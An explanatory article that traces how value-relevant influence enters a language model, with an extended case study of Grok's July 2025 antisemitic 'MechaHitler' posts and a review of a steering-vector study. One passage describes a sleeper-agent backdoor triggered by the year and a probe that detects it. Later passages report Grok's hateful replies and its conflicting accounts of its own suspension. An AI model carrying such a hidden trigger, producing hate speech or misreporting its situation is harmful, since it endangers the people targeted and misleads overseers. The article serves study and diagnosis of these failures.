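# Where value-relevant influence enters a language model between prompt and answer, and how to detect it

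## From prompt to answer: the stages and the terms

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. It predicts one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2023) traces the approach back to the statistical models of the 1990s. Today's large models mostly share one neural architecture, the Transformer. Developers usually train such a model further to hold conversations, and people then ask it questions, including some on which reasonable people disagree and some it perhaps ought to decline.

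A language model's answers can shift for reasons that have little to do with the question. Value-relevant influence is anything that changes which considerations a model favours in its answer, what it refuses, or which side it takes. It can come from training, from instructions that a company places before the user's message, from a random draw among possible next words, or from the way a researcher asks for the answer and scores it. The right fix depends on the source. If a single line of instructions caused a slant, for example, a company would waste a lot of money by retraining the model to correct it.

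Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chat assistant, "My colleague takes leftover painkillers home for her uninsured sister. Should I report her?" Half a dozen stages lie between that question and a scored answer, and any of them could change the advice.

### Two messages become one sequence

The hospital has a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message, such as "You assist ward staff. Put patient safety first." *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, explains that these models only continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they are chat-trained. Software therefore joins the system prompt and the nurse's question into one sequence with a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking and where the model's reply begins.

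Templates can differ even between models built from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from Mistral-7B. One uses instruction tags around each user message, the other uses a label for the speaker's role, and either model performs far worse with the wrong markers. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message. A developer can also write the first words of the reply and let the model continue from there, which helps produce answers in a fixed data format. If someone started the nurse's reply with "Yes, because", the reply would already favor one side before the model had computed anything.

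A tokenizer then cuts the joined text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run.

### From tokens to probabilities

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Each layer adds to its input and leaves the rest standing, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers speak of a residual stream: the running activation at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the update in two steps:

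$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer number, and $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream from the layer below, with one vector for each token position. $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention term, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the layer adds that term. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the term from a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron, and $h_\ell$ is the layer's output.

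Attention combines information from the current position and earlier ones, while the MLP works on each position separately. So when the model processes the word "report" in the nurse's question, the hospital's line about patient safety can affect that word's activation only through attention. A researcher can look for this influence by running the same question under two system prompts of equal length. Any difference in the activation at "report" then comes from the system prompts.

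Adding up all the updates gives the final state of the stream:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $h_0$ holds the vectors the tokens started with. Each addition has a known address, so a researcher can measure one, remove it, or put in one from another run. The additions do depend on each other, though: take out what layer 5 contributed, and every layer above receives a different stream and computes something different. The notation also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, most of which Barez and colleagues fold into the neighbouring computations by approximation.

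The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, which in the nurse's case belongs to the end of the template. It normalises that vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). This gives each token a score, called a logit, which the model then turns into a probability. A logit is high when the final vector and the token's row point the same way. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service assistant's final vector is (1.0, 0.5). The row for looking up the customer's order is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The row for denying the request is (−1.0, 0.0), so its logit is −1.0.

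The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

$p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ its logit. $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\exp$ is the exponential function, which makes every score positive, and the sum in the denominator runs over all $K$ tokens so that the probabilities add up to one. $T$ is the temperature, a number that divides the logits before sampling; higher values make unlikely tokens more likely (in the toy case, going from 0.5 to 2 cuts the top token's probability from 0.869 to 0.453). Divide the formula for one token by the formula for another and the denominators cancel:

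$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{T}\right)$$

At a given temperature, the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If "Yes" leads "No" by one point at a temperature of 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "Yes". An influence that adds two points to that lead raises the odds to about 20 to 1, and one that subtracts two points makes them about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "No".

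### One token at a time

At this point the model has produced a list of probabilities but no text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoding" for the procedures that turn those probabilities into a sequence of tokens, as distinct from training and prompting. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after cutting the list to either the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$ (top-p). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists another kind, grammar-constrained decoding, which rules out every token that would break a prescribed format. If the format allows only "A" or "B", the model cannot refuse, whatever its probabilities were.

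The software appends the chosen token to the context and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

with $c$ for the joined prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer and $n$ for its length. This is autoregressive generation: each token the model has produced becomes input for the next.

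Suppose the assistant gives "Report" a probability of 0.5 and "Talk" a probability of 0.4 as the opening word, and the draw picks "Talk". This decoding choice alters the later processing, because the model computes every subsequent activation with "Talk" in its context. A reply that opens with "Talk to her first" seldom goes on to recommend reporting to the ward manager straight away. If two answers show different activations in their fourth sentence, the cause may therefore be a draw in their first, even if the prompt and the weights are the same. Hydari and Iqbal make the same point about models that write out reasoning before they answer, since the reasoning is also a string of tokens and adds many more draws before the user reads a word.

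### Scoring, and what "value" means

The readout is the rule a researcher uses to turn the model's output into data. For the nurse's question, one readout compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token. Another uses forced choice, a question format that requires the model to pick one of the listed options. In a third, someone reads the full reply and labels the advice. These three readouts can give different results.

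Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* how much such decisions can matter. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The two acts in each pair violated different principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, loyalty and sanctity. If a model rates harm to people as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than desecration, it should rate harm as worse than desecration. If it doesn't, no ranking of the principles can account for its choices.

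Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking when the test required at least half the probability in each pair to be on the higher-ranked option. When the threshold was nine tenths, 8 fitted. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the results, as many evaluations do, four of the five models showed consistent and nearly identical rankings. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets.

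All of these figures come from first-token probabilities, with the models set to answer without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues call it an assumption that a first-token probability amounts to a preference, and models that reason first might do better. Even so, the result is a good reason to use the word "value" cautiously. In experiments of this kind, a value is a consideration that an answer favours, and the evidence for it is behaviour. An answer can favour loyalty without the model valuing loyalty the way a person does. A value in this sense requires only what Wasson and colleagues call moral performance, which is giving fitting answers. It does not require moral competence, which is giving those answers in response to the moral considerations at stake.

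Researchers who want a fixed list of considerations often use the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Advising the nurse to speak privately with her colleague reflects benevolence, which Schwartz defines as care for the people one is close to, while advising her to report the colleague reflects security and conformity. The labels are convenient, but Schwartz based the theory on surveys of people, and Wasson and colleagues cite several studies in which models' questionnaire answers lacked the structure that the underlying psychological theory predicts.

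### What makes a stage an entry stage

Suppose the assistant tells the nurse to report her colleague. Nobody can tell from that one answer which stage was responsible. The way to find out is to change one stage, hold the others fixed and compare the outcomes over many answers. Write $x$ for the setting of the stage under test, $r$ for the settings of all the other stages, and $Y$ for the scored outcome. The stage is an entry stage if some alternative setting $x'$ gives

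$$P(Y \mid x, r) \neq P(Y \mid x', r)$$

where the experimenter imposes $x$ and $x'$ and does not merely find them in the wild, where other things may differ too.

| Stage | What happens there | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets the model's weights | Swap in the model from before a training step |
| System prompt | Gives the operator's instructions | Delete the line about patient safety |
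| User message | Poses the question | Reword it and keep the meaning |
| Chat template | Marks speakers and opens the reply | Leave out a marker |
| Decoding | Turns probabilities into text | Raise the temperature |
| Readout | Turns text or probabilities into a score | Label the full reply instead of the first token |

If the assistant recommends reporting in 140 of 200 answers when the system prompt includes the line about patient safety, and in 90 of 200 when it doesn't, all else equal, then the system prompt is an entry stage for that recommendation. A single answer from each condition would provide very little evidence, because random token sampling alone could produce the difference.

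"Held fixed" applies to settings, so activations can still change. Deleting a line from the system prompt should change activations throughout the layers, because that is how the line takes effect. The table omits the layers for a related reason. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the model's computation at each step is deterministic given the weights and the input, provided numerical conditions are controlled. The layers therefore carry and transform an influence that came from somewhere else, unless somebody edits the activations during the run.

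Some of these changes can be made with a single setting. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, a manual page for a program that runs tests on models, shows separate settings for the system instruction, the question layout and the chat template. Holding everything else fixed is harder on a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal relay an argument from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that servers process several users' requests together and that the batch size can slightly alter the numerical results. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, even under greedy decoding, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

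A finding of this kind also holds only for the settings $r$ used in the test. For example, a system prompt might mainly make the assistant decline personnel questions. This would change the outcome a great deal when the assistant can reply freely, but it may change nothing when the format allows only "A" or "B". A researcher who tested only the restricted format would then wrongly conclude that the system prompt has no effect.

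### Where a difference is introduced, represented and visible

People often ask where a model's slant "is", which combines three questions: where a difference enters, where the activations carry it, and where it shows in the output. Identifying the stage where it enters answers only the first.

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant with and without the line about patient safety in its system prompt. Both answers begin "This is a hard position to be in," but they differ in the third sentence, where one recommends going to the ward manager and the other recommends a private talk. Suppose a classifier can also detect whether the line was present from the layer 20 activations at the last word of the nurse's question. The system prompt introduced the difference, the activations at layer 20 represent it, and it becomes visible in the third sentence. A researcher who scores only the first token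 will report that the line has no effect. Another who uses only the classifier might conclude that the preference for rules is located in layer 20, even though deleting the line from the system prompt would remove it.

Hydari and Iqbal similarly distinguish sources of variation, such as a sampled token, from their manifestations and consequences, such as a changed refund decision. Their scheme covers what an operator can log and replay, so it has no separate category for what the activations represent. Finding that out requires access to the model's internals and two families of methods. Reading methods measure activations without altering the run, for instance with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations) or a measure of how similar two activations are. Intervention methods change activations during a run, either by adding a chosen vector (steering)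 or by substituting activations from another run (activation patching), and record the effect on the answer.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the three locations differ. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that follows a hidden dangerous policy only when a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023. They built a detector from pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger. In one pair, the assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as a direction, then measured how far new activations pointed along it. The detector ranked prompts that set off the hidden policy above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. It used the activation at the last token of the prompt,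 so the difference was present in the activations before the model had written anything. The influence enters at two stages. Training put the policy in the model, and the year in the prompt switches it on; changing either while keeping the other fixed changes the behaviour.

The detector's success does not show that the model uses the direction the detector found. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe shows that information is present, but later layers may never use it. Interventions give better evidence of causation, but they also have limits. Steering can change an answer through a route the model does not ordinarily use. And if a researcher removes a piece of information and the answer stays the same, the model may still have used a second copy stored elsewhere.

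## Grok in July 2025: behaviour traced to lines of a system prompt

A developer can look for the source of an answer by editing the prompt and comparing the replies, without examining or changing the model's activations. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, said it did this in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok publicly praised Hitler. Users of the social network X can ask Grok questions by typing "@grok" in a post. xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on three lines of instructions.

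### The four days before the shutdown

On July 4 Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", according to the Daily Dot. That weekend xAI added an instruction to Grok's public system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, PolitiFact). Another new instruction was to assume that some information from the media is biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

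The next change was not visible to outsiders. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update to code "upstream" of the bot brought back a set of deprecated instructions at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. "Upstream" presumably means the software that assembles the bot's input before the model receives it. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement, lists eleven appended instructions. Several look harmless, such as those to reply in the language of the post and leave out links. Others call for a "maximally based" AI ("based" is internet slang for unapologetic about one's opinions) that does not defer to mainstream authority or media.

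On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* quotes a post in which Grok named a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and hinted that her surname explained why. xAI switched Grok off at 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update.

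Musk's first explanation, on July 9, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's longer statement came out in the night of July 11. Its staff had run "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions, an ablation being a test in which one removes part of a system to see what changes. They held these three responsible:

- a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
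- a line asking it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in the response;
- a line asking it to "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in the thread. The company singled out the tone instruction, which it said made Grok go along with earlier posts when it should have refused. It then deleted all the appended instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the replies to confirm that the problem was gone.

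### Finding a line by deleting it

An engineer can repeat the hospital comparison for each line of the prompt. She deletes the line, scores many replies to a thread that had produced bad ones, and puts the line back. If the bad replies mostly disappear without the line, it was necessary, at least for that thread and alongside the other lines. She can also remove all the suspect lines and restore only one at a time to see whether any is sufficient by itself. Replacing each deleted line with a neutral one of equal length is more careful, because shortening a prompt can also change the replies.

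xAI's statement has no counts. It gives neither the number of replies per condition nor the rate of bad replies with and without each line. Its talk of "core values" is also an interpretation, since a deletion test measures only how often some kind of reply occurs.

Single deletions can mislead when a line works only in combination with something else. The tone instruction has no political content whatsoever. In a thread about tomatoes it would produce a friendly reply about tomatoes. Suppose an engineer tests it in two kinds of thread, with these invented results:

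| Extremist replies | Hostile thread | Ordinary thread |
|---|---|---|
| Tone instruction present | 60 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Tone instruction deleted | 4 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The bad replies depend on the instruction and the hostile posts together, though how much each contributes is a further problem. Testing only hostile threads would make the instruction seem solely responsible, while testing only ordinary ones would make it seem harmless. Tests before a release can easily miss this interaction, because if one thread in a thousand is hostile, a random sample would yield about three extremist replies per 10,000 threads. xAI said that it tests Grok's system prompt against "the distribution of personas on X", which might well include few hostile threads, and instructions added by accident may not have gone through those tests anyway.

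Two lines can also have the same effect. An instruction to reply just like a human probably encourages imitation of the thread as well. If either line is enough to cause the behaviour, deleting just one won't stop it, so neither appears responsible. Restoring lines one at a time would reveal this, but it would miss a pair that causes the behaviour only in combination. Eleven instructions make 55 pairs and 2,048 possible subsets, and each needs a few hundred replies in several threads, so in practice engineers have to guess which combinations are worth testing.

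The combination I would most like to see tested is missing from xAI's account. -- 

The public prompt had contained the "politically incorrect" instruction since the weekend, but the statement does not mention it. If the engineers left that instruction in place in every run, their ablations could not show whether the three blamed lines depended on it. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, xAI also removed that instruction after the posts, so the fact that the posts stopped doesn't show this either.

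Others blame the public instruction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, a study by Han, Lim and colleagues of how requested values differ from trained ones, uses the incident to illustrate the risks of prompting. Their slides cite the "politically incorrect" line, including its condition that claims be "well substantiated", but none of the three lines that xAI named. Both accounts could be right if the public line permitted the behaviour and the appended lines caused the mimicry.

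### Prompt, posts or training

Grok presumably learned the antisemitic tropes in training. CBS News describes instructions, uncovered by Business Insider, for xAI's human "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Training of that kind might make a model more likely to produce such posts. But as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out, the change came after a single update, which is hard to explain by training data.

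A new model would explain an abrupt change. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up* relays a suggestion from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it on July 9. Walls's evidence is that Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's posts when users asked for its opinion. This evidence is suggestive at best, and xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model. A log of which model answered each post would show whether Grok 4 was already in use.

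Hostile posts in the thread are the third candidate cause, and Musk's "too compliant" remark points to them. They cannot explain every case, because Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. But text in the context can have a large effect. On July 15 xAI explained that Grok 4 had been giving "MechaHitler" as its surname because it had no surname, searched the web for one and found the meme (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The same word had returned through search results, which is a good reason not to infer a reply's cause from its wording.

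Three swaps would separate these explanations:

- Keep the model and the threads, and remove the appended instructions. If the extremist replies stop, the instructions were necessary.
- Keep the model and the instructions, and replace the hostile threads with ordinary ones. If the replies stop here as well, the instructions needed the threads.
- Keep the instructions and the threads, and substitute an earlier Grok or another company's model. If that model stays civil, Grok's training contributed.

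xAI also pointed out that no other service using its models was affected. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those services presumably lacked both the appended instructions and the X threads.

The update that xAI blamed may not explain all of Grok's strange replies, since the Daily Dot mentions some from as early as July 5, two days before it. Perhaps these earlier replies were milder and came from the weekend's public changes. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report of a rightward tilt appeared when the update had been live for almost nine hours, so its date doesn't show whether the tilt began before the update.

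### What outsiders could check

Two earlier incidents were easier to diagnose. In one, in February 2025, outsiders could read the instruction itself, because users spotted a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had not asked for approval.

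In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 AM on May 14, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Jennifer Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, had already suspected something similar. She told Newsday that it hardly mattered what people wrote to Grok, because it gave the same answer. When an answer stays the same across very different messages, the messages are unlikely to be its source. In July, Grok's replies depended on the thread, so the messages could not be ruled out in this way.

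After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, but these were of limited use for checking its account of the July incident. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the "not afraid to offend" line had never appeared in the published history. He also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand. Outsiders could save the posts, date the public changes and establish that a blamed line was missing from the public record, but they had to take xAI's word for the appended instructions, the time of the update, the ablations and the claim that the model was not at fault.

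Grok's own explanations add no evidence. Its reply to one user, that deprecated code had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts", repeats xAI's statement. When X suspended its account that August, its replies contained several conflicting reasons and sometimes a denial that the suspension had happened, as Futurism's *Grok Me This* recounts.

Published prompts made one substantial outside test possible. The New York Times used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". It named the left under the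 July 6 prompt, which included the "politically incorrect" instruction. A version of Grok for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Even if xAI wanted a general move to the right, its prompts did not produce one. The test is good evidence that the system prompt is an entry stage for Grok's political answers. It is much weaker evidence about the MechaHitler posts, because the reporters swapped whole prompts rather than individual lines and asked survey questions without a hostile thread.

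The eleven appended instructions are now public, so anyone could add them to a published prompt and run deletion tests on a Grok model. The result would still be approximate without the original threads, the exact order of the assembled input and the model that was running on July 8.

In late September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that its prompt repository was last updated on November 18, 2025, although the company had released several Grok models since. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Anyone repeating the Times test on a current Grok would probably have to extract the prompt from the chatbot, and could not be sure of getting all of it.

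## Values requested in a prompt and values learned in training

Deleting a line from Grok's prompt could show that the line mattered, but not what it changed inside the model. A chatbot can also favour security or tradition with no such line in its prompt, presumably because of its training. Suppose the hospital's assistant tells the nurse to report her colleague both when its system prompt says "You value security" and when it has no system prompt. Han and colleagues ask whether the same internal mechanism produces both answers. If it does, a detector built for requested values should also work for learned ones. According to Han and colleagues, earlier researchers decided largely by intuition whether to use value prompts when searching activations for values.

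Han and colleagues found a partial overlap between values requested in a prompt and values learned in training. The evidence for this overlap is fairly good, but it is much harder to tell what is distinctive about each, because their method also picks up things other than values.

### Two vectors for each value

The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations between people and chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's ten values. A model answered the messages both with an empty system prompt and with one that requested a value, for instance by stating "You value Stimulation" and defining the term. For each message, the researchers drew the value prompt at random from 500 prompts, made from five templates with 100 variations each. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters.

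GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each answer expressed the value in question. It was instructed to consider the intent behind an answer, not just phrases like "I value". For the message "How can I increase my salary?", an answer that recommended gaining skills, negotiating and seeking promotion counted as expressing achievement. Han and colleagues checked these labels against human annotations.

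The labels divide the answers into a set that expresses the value, $R_{\text{exp}}$, and a set that does not, $R_{\text{unexp}}$. The difference-of-means vector is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R_{\text{exp}}|}\sum_{r \in R_{\text{exp}}}\bar{a}(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R_{\text{unexp}}|}\sum_{r \in R_{\text{unexp}}}\bar{a}(r)$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of answers in a set, and $\bar{a}(r)$ is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of answer $r$. The sleeper-agent detector described earlier used the same subtraction on a different contrast. For each value at each layer, Han and colleagues computed one vector from the unprompted answers and another from the prompted ones.

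The two sets of answers can differ in more than the value. In the prompted condition, an answer that expresses security also follows the system prompt, so the prompted vector mixes security with compliance. The unprompted condition has no such instruction, but its sets probably differ in topic. Answers that express achievement will often come from questions about careers, so the unprompted vector for achievement may also encode a good deal about careers. Comparing several answers to the same message, some that express the value and some that don't, would remove most of this difference in topic.

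### Adding a vector and removing the overlap

To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and at every token position $t$:

$$a_t^{*} = a_t + \alpha v$$

where $a_t$ is the original activation, $a_t^{*}$ the altered one and $\alpha$ the strength. If the model's answers then express more security, adding the security vector was enough to cause the change.

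To choose the steering layer and strength, Han and colleagues used Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks respondents to rate, on a six-point scale, how much they resemble each person described. Middle layers worked best. Stronger steering raised the questionnaire scores further but damaged general ability, so they chose the highest strength that lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by less than five points. For Qwen2.5-7B this was $\alpha = 4$. They also used the questionnaire as one of their main tests, so its results probably look somewhat better than those from a fresh test would.

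They also tried the weights of a linear probe as a steering vector. The probes separated the two sets of answers well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 0.95. But at a strength of 5 on Qwen2.5-7B, the prompted probe raised questionnaire scores by only 1.87 points, compared with 2.84 for the prompted difference-of-means vector. A direction that detects a value very accurately can therefore be mediocre at changing it, and the best layers for detection and steering can differ.

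Next comes the overlap. To find out what the unprompted vector $v_u$ can do without the part it shares with the prompted vector $v_p$, the researchers subtract its projection:

$$v_{u \perp p} = v_u - \frac{\langle v_u, v_p\rangle}{\langle v_p, v_p\rangle}\,v_p$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If $v_u = (3, 4)$ and $v_p = (5, 0)$, the inner product is 15 and the squared length of $v_p$ is 25, so the projection of $v_u$ onto $v_p$ is $0.6 \times (5, 0) = (3, 0)$. Subtracting it from $v_u$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Subtracting the projection of $v_p$ onto $v_u$ from $v_p$ instead leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$.

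Both leftovers in this example have length 4, down from 5. The two vectors always lose the same proportion of their length, so unequal shortening cannot explain why one of them keeps more of its effect. The leftovers also point partly against each other, since their second coordinates have opposite signs. The cosine of two vectors measures how similar their directions are, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. In general, if the original vectors have a cosine of $c$, the leftovers have a cosine of $-c$. Han and colleagues report positive cosines between the prompted and unprompted vectors for the same value, so the leftovers have negative cosines, and adding one partly undoes the other.

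### The questionnaire and the free-form answers

The researchers extracted the vectors from answers produced in the English setting and tested them on questionnaires in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The table gives the rise in Qwen2.5-7B's scores, averaged across the five languages and ten values.

| Vector added | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free-form answers (0–10 scale) |
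|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

When Han and colleagues remove the overlap between the two vectors, the prompted vector keeps 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the unprompted vector keeps 27%. They infer that the prompted vector contains additional information, which probably explains why it steers more strongly.

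The free-form results give much less support for this. The model responded to the questionnaire items in its own words, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, scored the text. With the overlap removed, each vector keeps about half its effect, and the remaining effects differ by 0.04 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Before the overlap is removed, the unprompted vector does better than the prompted one in Chinese and Korean. The effects are also smaller relative to the scale. A rise of 2.21 on the questionnaire is 44% of the distance between its lowest and highest answers, whereas a rise of 1.04 in the free-form scores is about a tenth of their scale.

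So the prompted vector's advantage seems to be mostly in tasks where the model chooses from a list of options. The prompts may be partly responsible. One of the five templates gives the value a score of 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, and another contains a multiple-choice question with the answer "Strongly agree" already filled in. A vector built from answers to such prompts could push the model toward the top of a scale. This is only a guess, because the vectors were built from ordinary conversational replies, but extracting them again without those two templates would test it. A later section shows that political questionnaires have a similar problem with answer formats.

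The averages also hide large differences between languages. On the questionnaire, the unprompted leftover raised scores by 0.47 points on average, but it raised them by 1.28 in French and lowered them by 0.58 in Korean.

Other tests make it likely that the vectors contain more than questionnaire habits. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 3,000 dilemmas, discarded 27 by hand, and had GPT-4o-mini compare steered answers with unsteered ones. Both vectors increased expression of the target value. GPT-4o-mini had also sorted the answers used to derive the vectors, so an error in how it classifies a value could affect both the vector and the score. The researchers report, however, that other judge models gave consistent results. The most independent check uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games with ethical choices. Steering with the power vectors increased power-seeking and violations,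 and steering with the benevolence vectors reduced both.

### A direction common to all ten values

Prompts for different values change Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream in partly the same way. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one for each of ten values, and the differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.476. Two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine very close to zero. The average of the ten differences accounted for 48% to 68% of the variance among them. This overlap suggests that a value prompt does more than strengthen the requested value, because that alone should produce quite different changes for tradition and hedonism.

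The researchers interpret this common direction as compliance with the system prompt. Steering along it also made models more compliant on tasks unrelated to values, as long as they were capable of the tasks.

That interpretation is plausible, but the way the answers were sorted makes the result less surprising. In the prompted condition, every answer in the "expressed" set had complied with its prompt, whatever the value was, and the answers in the other set mostly had not. Subtracting one set from the other would therefore pick up compliance for all ten values, even if the model represented a value such as security identically whether it was requested in a prompt or learned in training. The common direction is good evidence that a value prompt engages something general, but weak evidence for a second, separate way of representing values.

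Prompts for and against a value can help distinguish steering towards that value from steering towards compliance with the prompt. Suppose one system prompt tells the hospital's assistant to put security first and another tells it to disregard security. Steering towards security should make the advice more cautious under both prompts, while steering towards compliance should make it more cautious under the first and less cautious under the second.

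Compliance may also help explain the unprompted leftover's low figure of 0.47 on the questionnaire. By construction, that leftover points against the difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors. In the numerical example, the difference is $(2, -4)$ and the leftover is $(0, 4)$. Adding the leftover therefore probably pushes the model away from compliance and also adds whatever is distinctive about the learned value. The questionnaire score reflects both effects.

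### Variety in the wording

Han and colleagues report more varied language with unprompted vectors than with prompted ones, but most of the difference disappears with a measure that corrects for text length. When they steered answers to the English dilemmas, 65.4% of the three-word sequences were distinct with unprompted vectors and 61.9% with prompted ones. Longer texts contain more repetition, however. After correcting for length, the scores are 0.552 and 0.547 for three-word sequences, and 0.298 in both cases for two-word sequences.

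A value prompt seems to make Qwen's answers slightly more repetitive. The better evidence comes from unsteered answers, in which 75.9% of three-word sequences were distinct with a value prompt, compared with 79.2% without one. The average lengths were almost the same.

The leftovers differ far more, with length-corrected scores of 0.627 for the unprompted one and 0.312 for the prompted one. Multiplying each vector by the unembedding matrix helps explain the difference, because it shows which tokens' logits the vector raises or lowers. The prompted leftover for achievement raises "achievement", "milestones" and "excellence", and a text full of such words will be repetitive. For conformity, the tokens that the prompted leftover raises most include "conformity", "harmony" and "traditions", which are also among those that the unprompted leftover lowers most.

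One would expect this from two vectors that point against each other. Han and colleagues conclude that the components unique to the unprompted side promote diversity. But steering away from a value's stock vocabulary would also make the wording more varied. If so, the finding reflects the repetitiveness of prompted values rather than a separate effect of the unprompted components.
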